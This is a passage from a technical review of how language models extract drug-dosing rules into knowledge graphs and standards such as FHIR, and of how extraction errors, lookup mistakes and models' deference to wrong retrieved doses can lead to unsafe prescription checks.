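The structure is mainly for instructions to one patient, though, so it has no field for age, weight, disease or kidney function. A prescription doesn't need them because the patient is already known, but a dosing rule does. Every field is also optional, so a record containing only the sentence "5-10 mg once daily" would be valid.

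HL7's *MedicationKnowledge (ePI)* fills much of this gap. It is a template for product information that places the dose in a larger record with a disease and a category such as target, minimum or maximum. It can also hold patient characteristics, each as a code, a quantity or a range, so it can record an age range such as "at least 8 and under 10 years". The template requires the disease but not the patient characteristics, so an entry for children could omit the age limits and still be valid. HL7 gives only an example list of characteristics, so two builders might code kidney function differently.

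A draft of the next FHIR release, described in HL7's *Dosage Regimes*, adds conditions and lets a formula replace a fixed amount. It also allows several limits on one dose, such as a fixed maximum and a maximum per kilogram. HL7 lists what the model still leaves out, including complex titration (adjusting a dose in stages according to the patient's response) and safety across several medicines, which is the problem in the abemaciclib case.

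In the same draft, HL7 considers storing dosing instructions as free text for a language model to interpret later. It notes that generative AI can mostly decode correct instructions, but that nobody can assume the result is right. HL7 advises builders to fill in the structured fields wherever software will support medication decisions, and to keep showing people the readable text as well.

The UCUM standard (Unified Code for Units of Measure) gives each unit a code that software can recognise. *Example MedicationRequest*, in the German FHIR prescription guide Medication IG DE, records a maximum of 10 mg per 24 hours using the UCUM codes "mg" and "h". The guide lists this example under "unsupported dosage", so a builder should check that local software can handle such a limit before relying on it.

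A UCUM code identifies the unit but not what it measures. The code "mg" does not distinguish milligrams of a salt from milligrams of the active drug, and "mg/kg" does not specify whether to use the patient's actual or ideal weight. The graph needs separate fields for those details.

A record can follow a standard and still be wrong. Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, used GPT-4o to extract 36 fields from each of ten Austrian medicine leaflets. Every field with a required format followed that format, but some of the contents were wrong. FHIR's validation checks structure, not meaning, so it would accept 50 mg in place of 5 mg.

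### From a sentence to a complete record

Written as a sentence, the rosuvastatin rule is that children from 8 to under 10 with heterozygous familial hypercholesterolemia start with 5–10 mg by mouth once daily. Phan and colleagues collected their drug information in or before 2024, mostly from Drugs.com monographs, so a builder should confirm the figures in the current label. Each field in the record below has a value or is marked for lookup.

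| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Rosuvastatin | In the sentence |
| Salt and form | To look up | Product label |
| Route | Oral | In the sentence |
| Indication | Heterozygous familial hypercholesterolemia | In the sentence |
| Minimum age | 8 years, inclusive | In the sentence |
| Maximum age | 10 years, exclusive | In the sentence |
| Weight limits | To look up | Rest of the monograph |
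| Amount | Lower limit 5, upper limit 10 | In the sentence |
| Unit | mg, not per kilogram | In the sentence |
| Amount applies to | One dose | Follows from "once daily" |
| Interval | 1 dose per 1 day | In the sentence |
| Treatment phase | Starting dose | In the sentence |
| Maximum dose | To look up | Rest of the monograph |
| Duration | To look up | Rest of the monograph |
| Kidney and liver conditions | To look up | Rest of the monograph |
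| Other drugs that change the dose | To look up | Rest of the monograph |
| Source | Document, edition, section and exact words | Copied during extraction |

Copying the 10 mg into the maximum field is an easy mistake. That figure is the top of the starting range, and the child's doctor may be allowed to go higher later. If the monograph has no separate maximum, the field should read "source gives no maximum".

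With the numbers in separate fields, ordinary software can compare the nine-year-old's 20 mg order with the upper limit and flag it. If the child has already taken rosuvastatin for a year, this starting-dose entry does not apply, and the software needs a maintenance entry. If the graph has none, the software should report that the entry is missing instead of using the starting dose.

A weight-based dose uses the same fields. For the *Red Book*'s high dose of amoxicillin, the amount is 80–90, the unit is mg/kg and the time covered is one day. Recording the time covered keeps the software from treating the daily total as a single dose.

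The rosuvastatin record is not ready for use while any field is still marked "to look up". The dose came from one sentence, but the kidney limits and maximum dose may be elsewhere in the monograph, so the person or model extracting the entry has to search the whole document.

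## How a language model fills the graph, and the errors it makes

Phan and colleagues filled the dose part of Rx Strategist's graph with a program that calls a language model once for each disease a drug treats. They describe the program in pseudocode (Algorithm 1) and in a paragraph of text, but the two descriptions differ on what the model receives. That input determines whether the doses came from a drug monograph or from the model's memory.

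### The loop in Rx Strategist

The program starts with an empty graph and a list of 1,780 active ingredients. For each ingredient, it goes through the age groups that have data, and for each age group, it calls the model once for every disease the ingredient treats. The model returns dose nodes and edges, and the program adds them to the graph along with the ingredient, the age group and the disease.

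Losartan, a blood-pressure drug, takes five calls because its sample record lists one disease for children and four for adults. Ingredients in the dataset treat three diseases on average, so the whole graph takes roughly 5,000 to 8,000 calls, depending on how many drugs treat the same disease in both age groups.

The pseudocode calls "LanguageModel(Disease)". Taken literally, this means the model receives only the name of a disease, such as "hypertension", without a monograph to copy from or the name of the drug being dosed. The program would then file the answer under losartan, and later file another answer to the same question under amlodipine, although the two drugs need very different doses.

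Phan and colleagues almost certainly did not build the graph that way. They describe extracting doses from the dataset, and their example graph contains phrases that look like lines from a monograph, such as one about adults who have not responded well enough to 20 mg of rosuvastatin. In the dataset, each disease name sits directly above its dosing text, so "Disease" is probably shorthand for both. The pseudocode is also loose in looking up diseases by age group alone, which would give losartan every adult disease in the data.

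The paper includes the prompts for judging prescriptions but not the one that generated the doses, so a reader can't tell whether the model had to copy doses from the text or could fill gaps from memory. The finished entries don't show which, because they have no source field. Anyone who rebuilt the system from the printed algorithm would get doses from the model's memory, with all the problems described earlier.

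Even if the model received the right passage each time and copied it perfectly, the loop would miss part of the monograph. *Losartan (Monograph)*, a page on Drugs.com, lists a starting dose of 50 mg once daily for adults with high blood pressure, or 25 mg if they are short of body fluid. Patients with a history of liver impairment should also start on 25 mg, but that advice comes later, under "Special Populations". The loop runs over age groups and diseases and has no step that reads this section, so the graph would still contain 50 mg for a patient with liver disease.

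This layout is common. According to the guide in AHFS Drug Information, the American reference whose monograph format Drugs.com uses, some information may appear in more than one section. Advice on children, for example, can appear under dosage, cautions or pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears the drug). A builder can avoid the gap by giving the model the whole monograph with every call, or by running a separate search for limits that apply across diseases.

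### What cleaning did to the text

Before running the loop, Phan and colleagues cleaned the monographs. They removed tabs and daggers, made the hyphens uniform, converted micrograms to milligrams and deleted layers of the data structure that they considered redundant. If cleaning introduces an error into a dose, even accurate extraction will copy that error into the graph.

For the conversion, Phan and colleagues used regular expressions, which are search patterns that match text by its form. A simple rule might find a number followed by "mcg", divide it by 1,000 and change the unit to "mg". They do not print their patterns, so the table below shows what this simple rule would do to four ordinary ways of writing a dose.

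| Source text | After conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mcg | 0.025 mg | Correct |
| 25 micrograms | 25 micrograms | No match, so the old unit remains |
| 10 to 15 mcg/kg | 10 to 0.015 mg/kg | The pattern converts only the second number |
| 1,500 mcg | 1,0.5 mg | The pattern starts after the comma and converts only the 500 |

A missed match does no harm as long as the unit stays with the number, but it causes a thousandfold error when later software assumes every dose is now in milligrams.

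For example, the US label for levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, recommends 10–15 micrograms per kilogram a day for babies up to three months old, according to NDCList, a website that reproduces drug labels. A 4 kg baby therefore needs 40–60 micrograms a day. If the conversion misses the unit, the range in the graph becomes 40–60 mg, which is 1,000 times too high.

Software that checked both ends of this range would flag every correct order as too low, and somebody would soon notice. Software that checked only the upper limit would pass the correct orders, but it would also pass an order for 500 micrograms, about ten times what the baby needs.

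Phan and colleagues removed daggers as non-essential, but AHFS Drug Information uses them to mark off-label uses, with a footnote at the end of the monograph. If a program deletes the dagger from such a text, nothing next to the dose shows that the use is off-label.

This problem seems not to have affected the Rx Strategist data, because Drugs.com prints the words "off-label" as well as the symbol. Its losartan monograph has the heading "Heart Failure† [off-label]", and the sample record in the Rx Strategist paper still reads "Heart Failure [off-label]". But the record now holds the off-label status only as part of the disease's name, so anyone who removed the bracketed text to match the name to a diagnosis of "heart failure" would lose the status.

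Whether a use is off-label can affect the dose check. The same monograph lists doses up to 150 mg once daily for heart failure, while the usual range for high blood pressure ends at 100 mg a day. A hospital may want a pharmacist to review an off-label dose above 100 mg before anyone dispenses it.

Comparison signs are just as easy to damage. The monograph gives losartan's dose for "Children ≥6 years of age". If a conversion program turned "≥" into ">", software that counts age in whole years would find no dose for a six-year-old.

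Deleting a layer of the data can also remove a condition, because headings often include conditions. Under high blood pressure in adults, the monograph has separate headings for losartan alone and for tablets that combine it with hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic. The combination is for initial treatment only in severe cases. Without the two headings, a model could attach the combination's doses to losartan alone.

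### How accurate extraction has been

Phan and colleagues tested Rx Strategist on whole prescriptions but did not measure how many of its graph entries were right. Other projects have compared extracted facts with the source text.

Sengupta, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *Medaka*, built the largest of these graphs. They downloaded about 13,000 leaflets from the website of Ireland's medicines regulator, converted the PDFs to plain text and gave each leaflet to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The smaller Mistral 7B could not process a whole leaflet, which typically has 4,000 to 8,000 words, and splitting the text caused repetition and omissions.

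The model had to write triples, statements that each link a drug to one fact. The prompt allowed nine kinds of link, including side effects, warnings, ingredients, storage, tablet colour and dosing information. The model processed every leaflet five times, and the program kept the triples that appeared in at least three of the five outputs.

The program then changed all the text to lowercase so that duplicates would match. This is harmless for side effects but risky for doses, because "MU" can stand for a million units and "mU" for a thousandth of a unit, and both become "mu" in lowercase.

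Sengupta and colleagues checked by hand all 3,549 triples from 100 randomly chosen leaflets. They judged 96.6% correct, 0.9% wrong and 2.5% incomplete. They also searched ten leaflets for facts the model had missed. The graph lacked 79 of the 619 facts in those leaflets, so its recall (the share of facts it included) was 87.2%.

These are good results for a process with so little human work, but the full graph has 466,359 edges. If its error rates match those in the sample, where 34 of 3,549 edges were wrong, it contains about 4,500 wrong edges and another 11,600 incomplete ones. Missing facts are the larger problem. At the rate found in the ten leaflets, the graph lacks around 68,000 facts, although ten leaflets are a small sample for that estimate.

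### Why the rate for doses may be worse

Sengupta and colleagues give no separate figure for dosing information, and the overall rate is a poor guide to it. A leaflet usually lists many side effects and only a few doses, so errors in the doses barely affect the overall rate.

Suppose that 5% of the checked triples, or 177, were about doses, and that these included 18 of the 34 wrong triples. Then 10% of the doses would be wrong, compared with 0.5% of everything else, and the overall error rate would still be 0.9%. The 5% and the 18 are invented, but they are consistent with the published figures.

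There is also reason to expect doses to be harder than side effects. A side effect is often a single word that the model only has to copy, but a dosing entry has about a dozen fields, and one wrong field can make the whole entry wrong. If a model copied each of 12 fields correctly 99% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, only about 89% of its entries would be completely right.

Medaka's triples attach dosing information to a drug as free text, so they do not fully test whether the model puts the right number in a field such as "maximum".

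The incomplete triples also deserve more weight in a dosing graph. Sengupta and colleagues describe a triple that listed iron as an inactive ingredient of a painkiller, when the leaflet listed iron oxide. This hardly matters for an inactive ingredient, but confusing a compound with the element in it can change a dose by a factor of three, as with ferrous sulfate and iron. A dose without its age limit is also incomplete, and it can do as much harm as a wrong number.

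### Results for doses and other limits

Zhu and colleagues report separate figures for the records that PharmGraph-Auditor stores in tables, which hold doses and other numerical limits. Their program converts each PDF to structured text, splits it at the headings, and sends each section to a model with instructions for that subject. For example, the dosage section goes to a "Dosage Agent".

They compared the output with records that a senior pharmacist had extracted by hand. They also tested two simpler methods that both gave GPT-4o the whole document at once. One let the model choose its own fields, and the other supplied the fields and one worked example. In the table below, precision is the share of extracted table records that were correct, and recall is the share of the pharmacist's table records that the system found.

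| Method | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, no fixed fields | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| Whole document, fixed fields and one example | GPT-4o | 80% | 76% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | GPT-4o | 80% | 82% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 84% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | Qwen3-32B | 88% | 85% |

Zhu and colleagues write that their system beat both simpler methods on every measure, but with GPT-4o the method without fixed fields had the highest precision. This may be because a model without instructions extracts mainly the plainest facts. Splitting the document by section helped the model find more of the rules but did not make its records more accurate.

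At a precision of 80%, one record in five is wrong, so more than 10,000 of the roughly 53,000 rows needed for Rx Strategist's ingredients would contain an error. Not all of these errors would be dangerous. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how closely a record had to match the pharmacist's, so a difference in wording may have counted as an error.

The sample may also be smaller than it looks. The paper gives recall to four decimal places, and those figures are consistent with a total of 148 table records, about as many as five documents contain, but not with the pharmacist's full collection of 2,951. If the scores come from so few records, the gap between 80% and 88% could be due to chance, and the table would not justify choosing Qwen3 over GPT-4o.

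Kirchsteiger and colleagues scored individual fields for Austrian leaflets. Their program put 42 questions about each leaflet to GPT-4o. When a section was complicated, the program first had the model extract it and then asked about the details. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it was complete.

Of the 36 fields, 20 were right in all ten leaflets. The fields that a dosing entry needs did less well.

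| Field | Leaflets with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Dose and rate | 9 of 10 |
| Dosing instructions | 9 of 10 |
| Strength with unit | 8 of 10 |
| Maximum dose per intake | 8 of 10 |
| Interactions with other medicines | 3 of 10 |
| Precautions | 2 of 10 |

An entry needs several of these fields at once. Dose, strength and maximum were all correct in between five and eight leaflets, depending on how much the failures overlapped. GPT-4o got the precautions, which can contain the kidney and liver conditions, fully right in only two leaflets. Most of the failures in the precautions were grouping errors, in which the model split up information that belonged together. These are less serious than inventing or losing a condition.

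Some of the problems came from leaflets that covered several strengths of a product and gave different dosing instructions without making clear which instruction applied to which strength. A model cannot extract a single correct dose from a text like that and should flag the source as ambiguous.

These two projects are the best evidence on doses, and both suggest that 80% to 90% of the records or fields are right, well below Medaka's overall 96.6%. Both samples are small. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

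*A multi-agent GraphRAG framework for pharmacotherapy safety verification in clinical decision support* (Ryzhenko, Burlaka and colleagues, August 2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.2-Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. One model extracted triples from medical text, and a second model, the critic, accepted, rewrote or rejected them. The study tested five models on 12 short cases, with and without the critic.

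Without the critic, 46% of the extracted triples were right and the models found 44% of the expected ones. With the critic, both figures rose to 61%. These scores are much lower than Medaka's, but the marking was much stricter. All three parts of a triple had to match the expected wording, apart from capital letters and extra spaces. A model that wrote "renal failure" where the answer key had "kidney failure" would be marked wrong.

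The evidence that the critic helped is weak. A statistical model that used all the results showed a clear improvement (p < 0.01), but a more cautious permutation test did not (p = 0.11 to 0.18). Ryzhenko and colleagues prefer the statistical model because it accounts for some cases being harder than others. But five models answering the same 12 cases do not provide 60 independent tests, so the cautious result deserves more weight than they give it.

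The differences between subjects are more useful for a dosing graph. Most models extracted side effects and monitoring advice perfectly. On conditional statements, such as a drug being unsuitable only below a certain level of kidney function, Gemini 3 Flash was perfect and Llama 3.3 scored 0.5 out of 1. Most models scored close to zero on interactions and risks.

The 12 cases cover at least six subjects, so some of these scores may rest on a single case. But Kirchsteiger and colleagues also found that drug interactions were among the hardest fields. Doses that change because of another drug, such as abemaciclib's dose when taken with rifampin, are therefore likely to be among the least reliable entries in a generated graph.

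### The kinds of wrong entry

Different kinds of error need different checks, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds occurred. The table below gives an example of each main kind. The levothyroxine doses come from the US label and the losartan doses from the Drugs.com monograph. The wrong entries are made up for illustration.

| Error | Reference text | Wrong entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
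| Wrong number | Losartan, children: start with 0.7 mg/kg a day, maximum 1.4 mg/kg a day | Start with 1.4 mg/kg a day | A 20 kg child starts on 28 mg instead of 14 mg |
| Wrong unit | Losartan, children: start with 0.7 mg/kg a day | Start with 0.7 mg a day | The same child's correct dose of 14 mg looks 20 times too high |
| Daily total read as a single dose | Losartan, adults: 25–100 mg a day, in one or two doses | 25–100 mg per dose, up to twice a day | The daily limit rises from 100 mg to 200 mg |
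| Wrong age band | Levothyroxine: 10–15 mcg/kg a day up to 3 months, 5–6 mcg/kg a day from 1 to 5 years | 10–15 mcg/kg a day from 1 to 5 years | A 12 kg toddler's range becomes 120–180 mcg instead of 60–72 mcg |
| Lost condition | Losartan, adults: start with 50 mg, or 25 mg if short of body fluid | Start with 50 mg | A dehydrated patient starts on twice the recommended dose |
| Lost negation | Losartan: not recommended for children with creatinine clearance below 30 | Losartan, children with clearance below 30: 0.7 mg/kg a day | The software passes a drug that the child should not have |
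| Omission | Losartan, adults with a history of liver impairment: start with 25 mg | No entry | The software falls back on the general dose of 50 mg |
| Contradictory duplicates | Losartan, adults: 25–100 mg a day (manufacturer) or 50–100 mg a day (some experts) | Two entries with the same conditions | An order for 25 mg passes or fails depending on which entry the software finds |

The wrong number in the first row appears in the source. The starting dose and the maximum are in the same passage, so a reviewer who searched the monograph for "1.4 mg/kg" would find it and might approve the entry. A dose with a misplaced decimal point, such as 7 mg/kg, is easier to catch because it appears nowhere in the text.

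Models can also change a dose by altering a single word. In an earlier project on prescription directions from Amazon Pharmacy, standard language models made more errors than the rule-based methods pharmacies already used, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Bayati, one of the researchers, points out that training barely penalises a model for a small slip such as turning "weekly" into "daily". People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so this slip would give them seven times the intended dose.

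Wrong age bands often come from tables, because the columns can disappear when a program turns a web page or PDF into plain text. The levothyroxine table then becomes a single list in which each age is followed by its dose. If the program drops one line, every later dose can end up next to the wrong age. A model may also invent an age band. In early tests, Kirchsteiger and colleagues found that GPT-4o produced doses for age groups that the leaflet did not mention. They largely solved this by telling the model to answer "None" when the leaflet had no information.

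Programs that turn sentences into triples are known to mishandle negation. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", from which an extraction program may drop the "not" and store the statement that Einstein won the prize for relativity.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that builders should stop extracting relationships. Their system links names to the original passages and has a language model interpret them when someone asks a question. This preserves negations such as "not", but it is poorly suited to dose checking because a model would have to interpret the dosing text again for every patient.

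An omission is easiest to miss when the graph has a more general entry for the same drug. If losartan had no adult dose, the software could report the gap. With only the liver entry missing, the software finds the ordinary adult dose, and nothing in the graph indicates that a lower one exists. A reviewer who checks only the finished entries won't find the gap either. The only way to find it is to compare the graph with the reference text, which is why Sengupta and colleagues measured omissions on ten leaflets and not on all 100.

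Contradictory entries can appear even when the model copies every dose correctly. The losartan monograph gives two ranges, one from the manufacturer and one from "some experts", and if the extraction drops those attributions, the graph is left with two conflicting rules. Extracting from separate passages adds more conflicts because, as Zhuang and colleagues point out, nothing compares the results across the whole collection. In Rx Strategist's loop, each call handles one disease and one age group, so the model cannot check a new entry against the ones it wrote earlier.

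## How a wrong entry becomes wrong advice

A wrong entry can cause harm only when software retrieves it and uses it to judge an order. The lookup can also fail when every entry is correct, because the software may retrieve a dose meant for a different disease or age group.

### A lookup in Rx Strategist

Rx Strategist converts the photographed prescription to text, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorts the text into fields such as age group, diagnosis and dose. A program then looks for each ingredient in the database. Because spelling varies (one sample prescription has "Amlodipin" for amlodipine), the program also accepts similar names. This can confuse drugs such as hydralazine, for high blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, whose names differ in three of their eleven letters.

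Next, the program checks whether the drug suits the diagnosis. Vietnamese hospitals record diagnoses with ICD-10 codes from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, such as I10 for high blood pressure. Phan and colleagues used models such as GPT-3.5 to assign codes to the diseases that each drug treats, so this part of the database also depends on a model's output. If a drug is missing from the database, a language model proposes its codes during the check. Phan and colleagues advise treating these codes with caution.

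According to the paper, a drug is appropriate only if the patient has every disease the drug treats. Taken literally, this rule would reject losartan for patients with high blood pressure unless they also have heart failure and diabetic kidney disease. The system approved 83% of the acceptable drugs in its test, so the program probably requires only one matching disease.

The program also compares only the first three characters of each code. Type 2 diabetes is E11.9 without complications and E11.2 with kidney complications, but both become E11. If one match is enough, losartan would pass as a treatment for diabetic kidney disease in a patient whose kidneys are healthy.

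Drugs that pass this check go on to the dose lookup, which the paper sets out as Algorithm 2:

1. Find the diseases that the graph links to the drug for the patient's age group.
2. If the patient's diagnosis is not among them, have a language model choose the closest one.
3. Assign the patient's age to one of the graph's age ranges.
4. Retrieve the doses for that drug, disease and age range.
5. If there are none, report that no dosage information is available. Otherwise, return the doses.

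The weak point is step 2, which has no option for when none of the diseases fits. The only option to refuse comes in step 5, after the model has usually substituted a disease that does have a dose. The algorithm also takes the patient's age as an input, but not weight, kidney function or the drug's route of administration.

If several doses match, the pseudocode returns all of them, but the text describes a system that selects the most appropriate one with "additional guidance from the language model". A builder who followed the pseudocode would still need a rule for choosing one dose.

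### A correct dose for the wrong disease or age

Suppose a nine-year-old's record reads "familial hypercholesterolemia". A child with the heterozygous form of this disease inherited the faulty gene from one parent, and a child with the much rarer and more severe homozygous form inherited it from both. At this age, the recommended dose of rosuvastatin is 5–10 mg a day for the heterozygous form and 20 mg a day for the homozygous form.

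Suppose also that the graph has correct entries for both forms. The two forms share category E78, so the drug passes the diagnosis check. The wording in the record matches neither entry exactly, so the language model has to pick one. If it picks the heterozygous form, the software flags an order for 20 mg, but if it picks the homozygous form, the order passes and a child with the milder disease gets at least twice the recommended dose. A pharmacist would ask the doctor which form the child has, but Algorithm 2 has no step for asking.

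A program can just as easily apply the wrong age range. In the sample prescription, dated 17 May 2023, the age field contains the patient's year of birth, "1956". If a prescription with the same date listed "2013" for a child, the child could have been nine or ten. The maximum rosuvastatin dose for heterozygous familial hypercholesterolemia rises from 10 mg to 20 mg on the tenth birthday, so the birth year isn't enough to determine whether 20 mg is acceptable. A program that subtracts 2013 from 2023 gets ten and approves 20 mg, even if the child is still nine.

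Only 923 of the 1,780 ingredients in the dataset have an entry for use in children. For the other 857, Algorithm 2 should report that it found no diseases or doses for a child. But the text also allows the model to suggest "the closest available dosage information", which could be the adult dose.

### What happens to patients on adjusted doses

Because Rx Strategist flags any order that differs from the starting dose, it raises false alarms on doses that doctors have rightly increased. It can also give the wrong verdict when a patient needs a lower dose.

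If the graph lacks losartan's 25 mg starting dose for adults with a history of liver impairment, the software flags a correct order for 25 mg and accepts an order for 50 mg. A doctor who trusts the alert would double the dose.

Phan and colleagues meant the flag to prompt a closer look. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a hospital would get many alerts. If 100 patients took losartan long term and 40 had moved up to 100 mg, the software would flag those 40 prescriptions at every renewal. The remedy is to record whether a patient is new to the drug, and to compare other patients' orders with the maintenance range and the maximum dose.

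### Errors that stay silent

Whether anyone notices a wrong entry depends largely on the direction of the error. For a seven-year-old who weighs 20 kg and has high blood pressure, the losartan monograph gives a maximum of 1.4 mg per kilogram a day, or 28 mg. The table shows how the software handles an acceptable order and an excessive one if it checks only the maximum.

| Maximum stored in the graph | Daily limit for this child | Order for 21 mg (acceptable) | Order for 56 mg (twice the maximum) |
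|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 mg/kg (correct) | 28 mg | Pass | Flag |
| 14 mg/kg (misplaced decimal point) | 280 mg | Pass | Pass (false approval) |
| 0.7 mg/kg (starting dose copied into the maximum field) | 14 mg | Flag (false alarm) | Flag |

The checker correctly accepts every acceptable order when the limit is 14 mg/kg, so nothing draws attention to the error. The limit of 0.7 mg/kg causes a false alarm that doctors are likely to complain about, but a doctor who believed it would cut the dose to 14 mg and might leave the child's blood pressure too high.

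For minimum doses the directions are reversed, but errors that loosen the rule are still the ones that produce no alert. A stored minimum that is too low lets underdoses through, which is dangerous with antibiotics, and one that is too high causes false alarms.

Complaints therefore lead staff to fix rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too loose, because a missed overdose triggers no alert. Suppose a new graph had 50 rules of each kind, and complaints led staff to fix 40 of the strict ones. Of the 60 remaining errors, 50 would be rules that are too loose. Doctors would see fewer false alarms and might conclude that the graph had become safe, although it would miss as many overdoses as before.

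### Does the language model notice a wrong dose?

When a language model writes the final verdict, it might recognise that a retrieved dose is wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models do this, using 1,294 questions in six subject areas. Of these, 249 were about drug doses and came from UpToDate, a widely used clinical reference. Each model answered first from memory and then with a document that contained an answer. Altered versions of the dosing documents gave doses between 0.1 and 10 times the true one.

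When its own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and kept its own 33% of the time. Claude 3 Opus did best of the six models, adopting the wrong answer 31% of the time. These models are old now, and the percentages cover all six areas tested, which include sports records and place names as well as doses.

The further a document's figure was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

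A model in the final step is therefore more likely to catch an absurd dose than a plausible one. Many extraction errors are plausible. For example, copying the maximum dose into the starting-dose field doubles a child's first dose of losartan. Wu and colleagues also found that models adopted the document's answer more often when they were less sure of their own. This is a problem for rare drugs and young children, where a model is likely to be unsure and the reference texts often contain little information.

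False information still misleads newer models. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, added one false statement to medical multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model abandoned an answer it had previously got right. The lower and higher figures for each model below come from different reasoning settings.

| Model | Correct answers abandoned after one false statement |
|---|---|
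| GPT-5.4 | 36–40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40–43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62–65% |

Across all 11 model configurations, false thresholds and reference values misled the models 61% of the time. Statements that seemed to come from a guideline or other official document misled them 70% of the time, compared with 19% for claims attributed to the patient. A dosing entry has both of the features that misled the models, because it is a threshold presented as official information. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly but made Gemini worse.

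These rates probably overstate the danger from accidental errors, because another model wrote each false statement to support a wrong answer. Clinicians who reviewed a sample also judged that the original answer clearly remained correct in only 84% of cases. But a warning in the prompt that the added information might be false reduced the false statements' success rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models tested.

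A model may give an entry more weight because of its format. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two contradictory rules for the same mathematical task, one in formal notation and one in prose. Among the answers that matched either rule, 87% followed the formal one. If models treat doses the same way, a model given a database row with a limit of 14 mg/kg and a quoted source sentence with a limit of 1.4 mg/kg may follow the row. Supplying the source text would then not be enough to protect the patient, although nobody has shown this effect for doses.

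In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) replaced the correct answers to general-knowledge questions in a knowledge graph with wrong ones. Given the altered graph data, Qwen3.5-35B correctly answered only 8% of the questions it could answer correctly alone, although the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. When the researchers had the model write down what it knew before answering, and gave it those notes along with the graph data, it answered 67% correctly.

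That method is promising, but a dosing system should not let the model overrule the graph freely. Pham and Tran show mathematically that the best policy depends on how often the retrieved information is right, and that as this share approaches 100%, the best policy is to follow the information. Suppose a graph has 980 correct entries and 20 wrong ones. A model that rejected half of the wrong entries and 4% of the correct ones would stop 10 errors but discard about 39 correct doses. Disagreement between the model and the graph is a good reason to have a pharmacist check the entry, but it does not justify replacing the dose automatically.

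### Correct rules that models misapply

A correct entry can also lead to wrong advice if a language model applies it badly. Kousar and colleagues compiled DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, mostly from public Reddit discussions. One question is about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this because the total matched a daily limit of 4,000 mg, but it overlooked the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

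In 114 of the questions, the label rules prohibited the dose. The eight models wrongly approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of these doses. Another 42 questions lacked essential information, such as the time of the last dose, so the right answer was that there wasn't enough information to decide. The table gives results for five of the models, with and without a sheet of correct dosing rules in the prompt.

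| Model | Prohibited doses approved, without rules | With rules | Missing information recognised, without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% | 48.2% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.2% | 40.4% | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.8% | 28.9% | 69.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 14.9% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.0% | 14.9% | 57.1% | 40.5% |

Although the rules raised accuracy, most models detected missing information less often when given them. GPT-5.4-mini had the largest drop, from detecting 29 of the 42 incomplete questions to detecting 14. Perhaps a rule in the prompt makes a question appear answerable, though the study does not establish the cause. A dose retrieved from a graph serves the same function as the rule sheet, so a model given a correct dose per kilogram may fail to detect that the child's weight is missing.

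Kousar and colleagues also gave the models a checklist covering the strength, earlier doses, timing, daily total and any missing information. False approvals fell in all eight models, and GPT-5.4-mini made none. But it avoided them by giving no decision so often that its accuracy fell to 31%, slightly below the 32% it would have scored by approving every dose. With the checklist and the rules together, false approvals fell in seven models and accuracy rose in seven, so a builder who has to use a model for this step should supply both.

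Most of the questions came from consumers, and all concerned adults' use of two drugs, so the percentages don't carry over to hospital prescriptions. Hospital software also has an advantage over these models, because an electronic order already has the dose and interval in separate fields. A simple program that Kousar and colleagues wrote to extract those details from the questions could process only 38 of the 230.

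### How many prescriptions a wrong entry reaches

A small share of wrong entries can affect a much larger share of prescriptions, because many patients take several drugs. If 2% of the entries that the software looks up are wrong, each lookup has a 98% chance of being right. For a prescription with six drugs, the chance that all six lookups are right is 0.98⁶, or about 89%, so about 11% of such prescriptions involve at least one wrong entry.

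| Share of looked-up entries that are wrong | Six-drug prescriptions that touch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 74% |

The last row uses the error rate that Zhu and colleagues measured for table records extracted with GPT-4o, before any checking.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong entry on a prescription does not make another more likely. In practice, errors may cluster. A model that misread a table in one monograph may have misread similar tables for related drugs, and doctors often prescribe related drugs together. In the extreme case, where all six entries are always right or wrong together, only 2% of prescriptions would be affected, but each of those would have six wrong entries. However the errors cluster, the share of prescriptions affected cannot exceed 12%, which is six times 2%, and the average number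 of wrong entries per prescription is 0.12 in every case.

The lookup can also introduce errors. If 2% of entries are wrong and, in another 3% of lookups, the software picks an entry that is correct but meant for a different disease or age, about 5% of lookups go wrong and the share of affected prescriptions rises to 26%.

The share of wrong entries differs from the share of wrong lookups because doctors prescribe some drugs far more often than others. Suppose 20 of a graph's 1,000 entries are wrong, and one of them is for a drug that appears on 20% of prescriptions. That entry affects all of those prescriptions. If the other 19 each apply to one prescription in 10,000, together they affect less than 0.2%. A builder should therefore weight each error by how often the hospital uses that entry.

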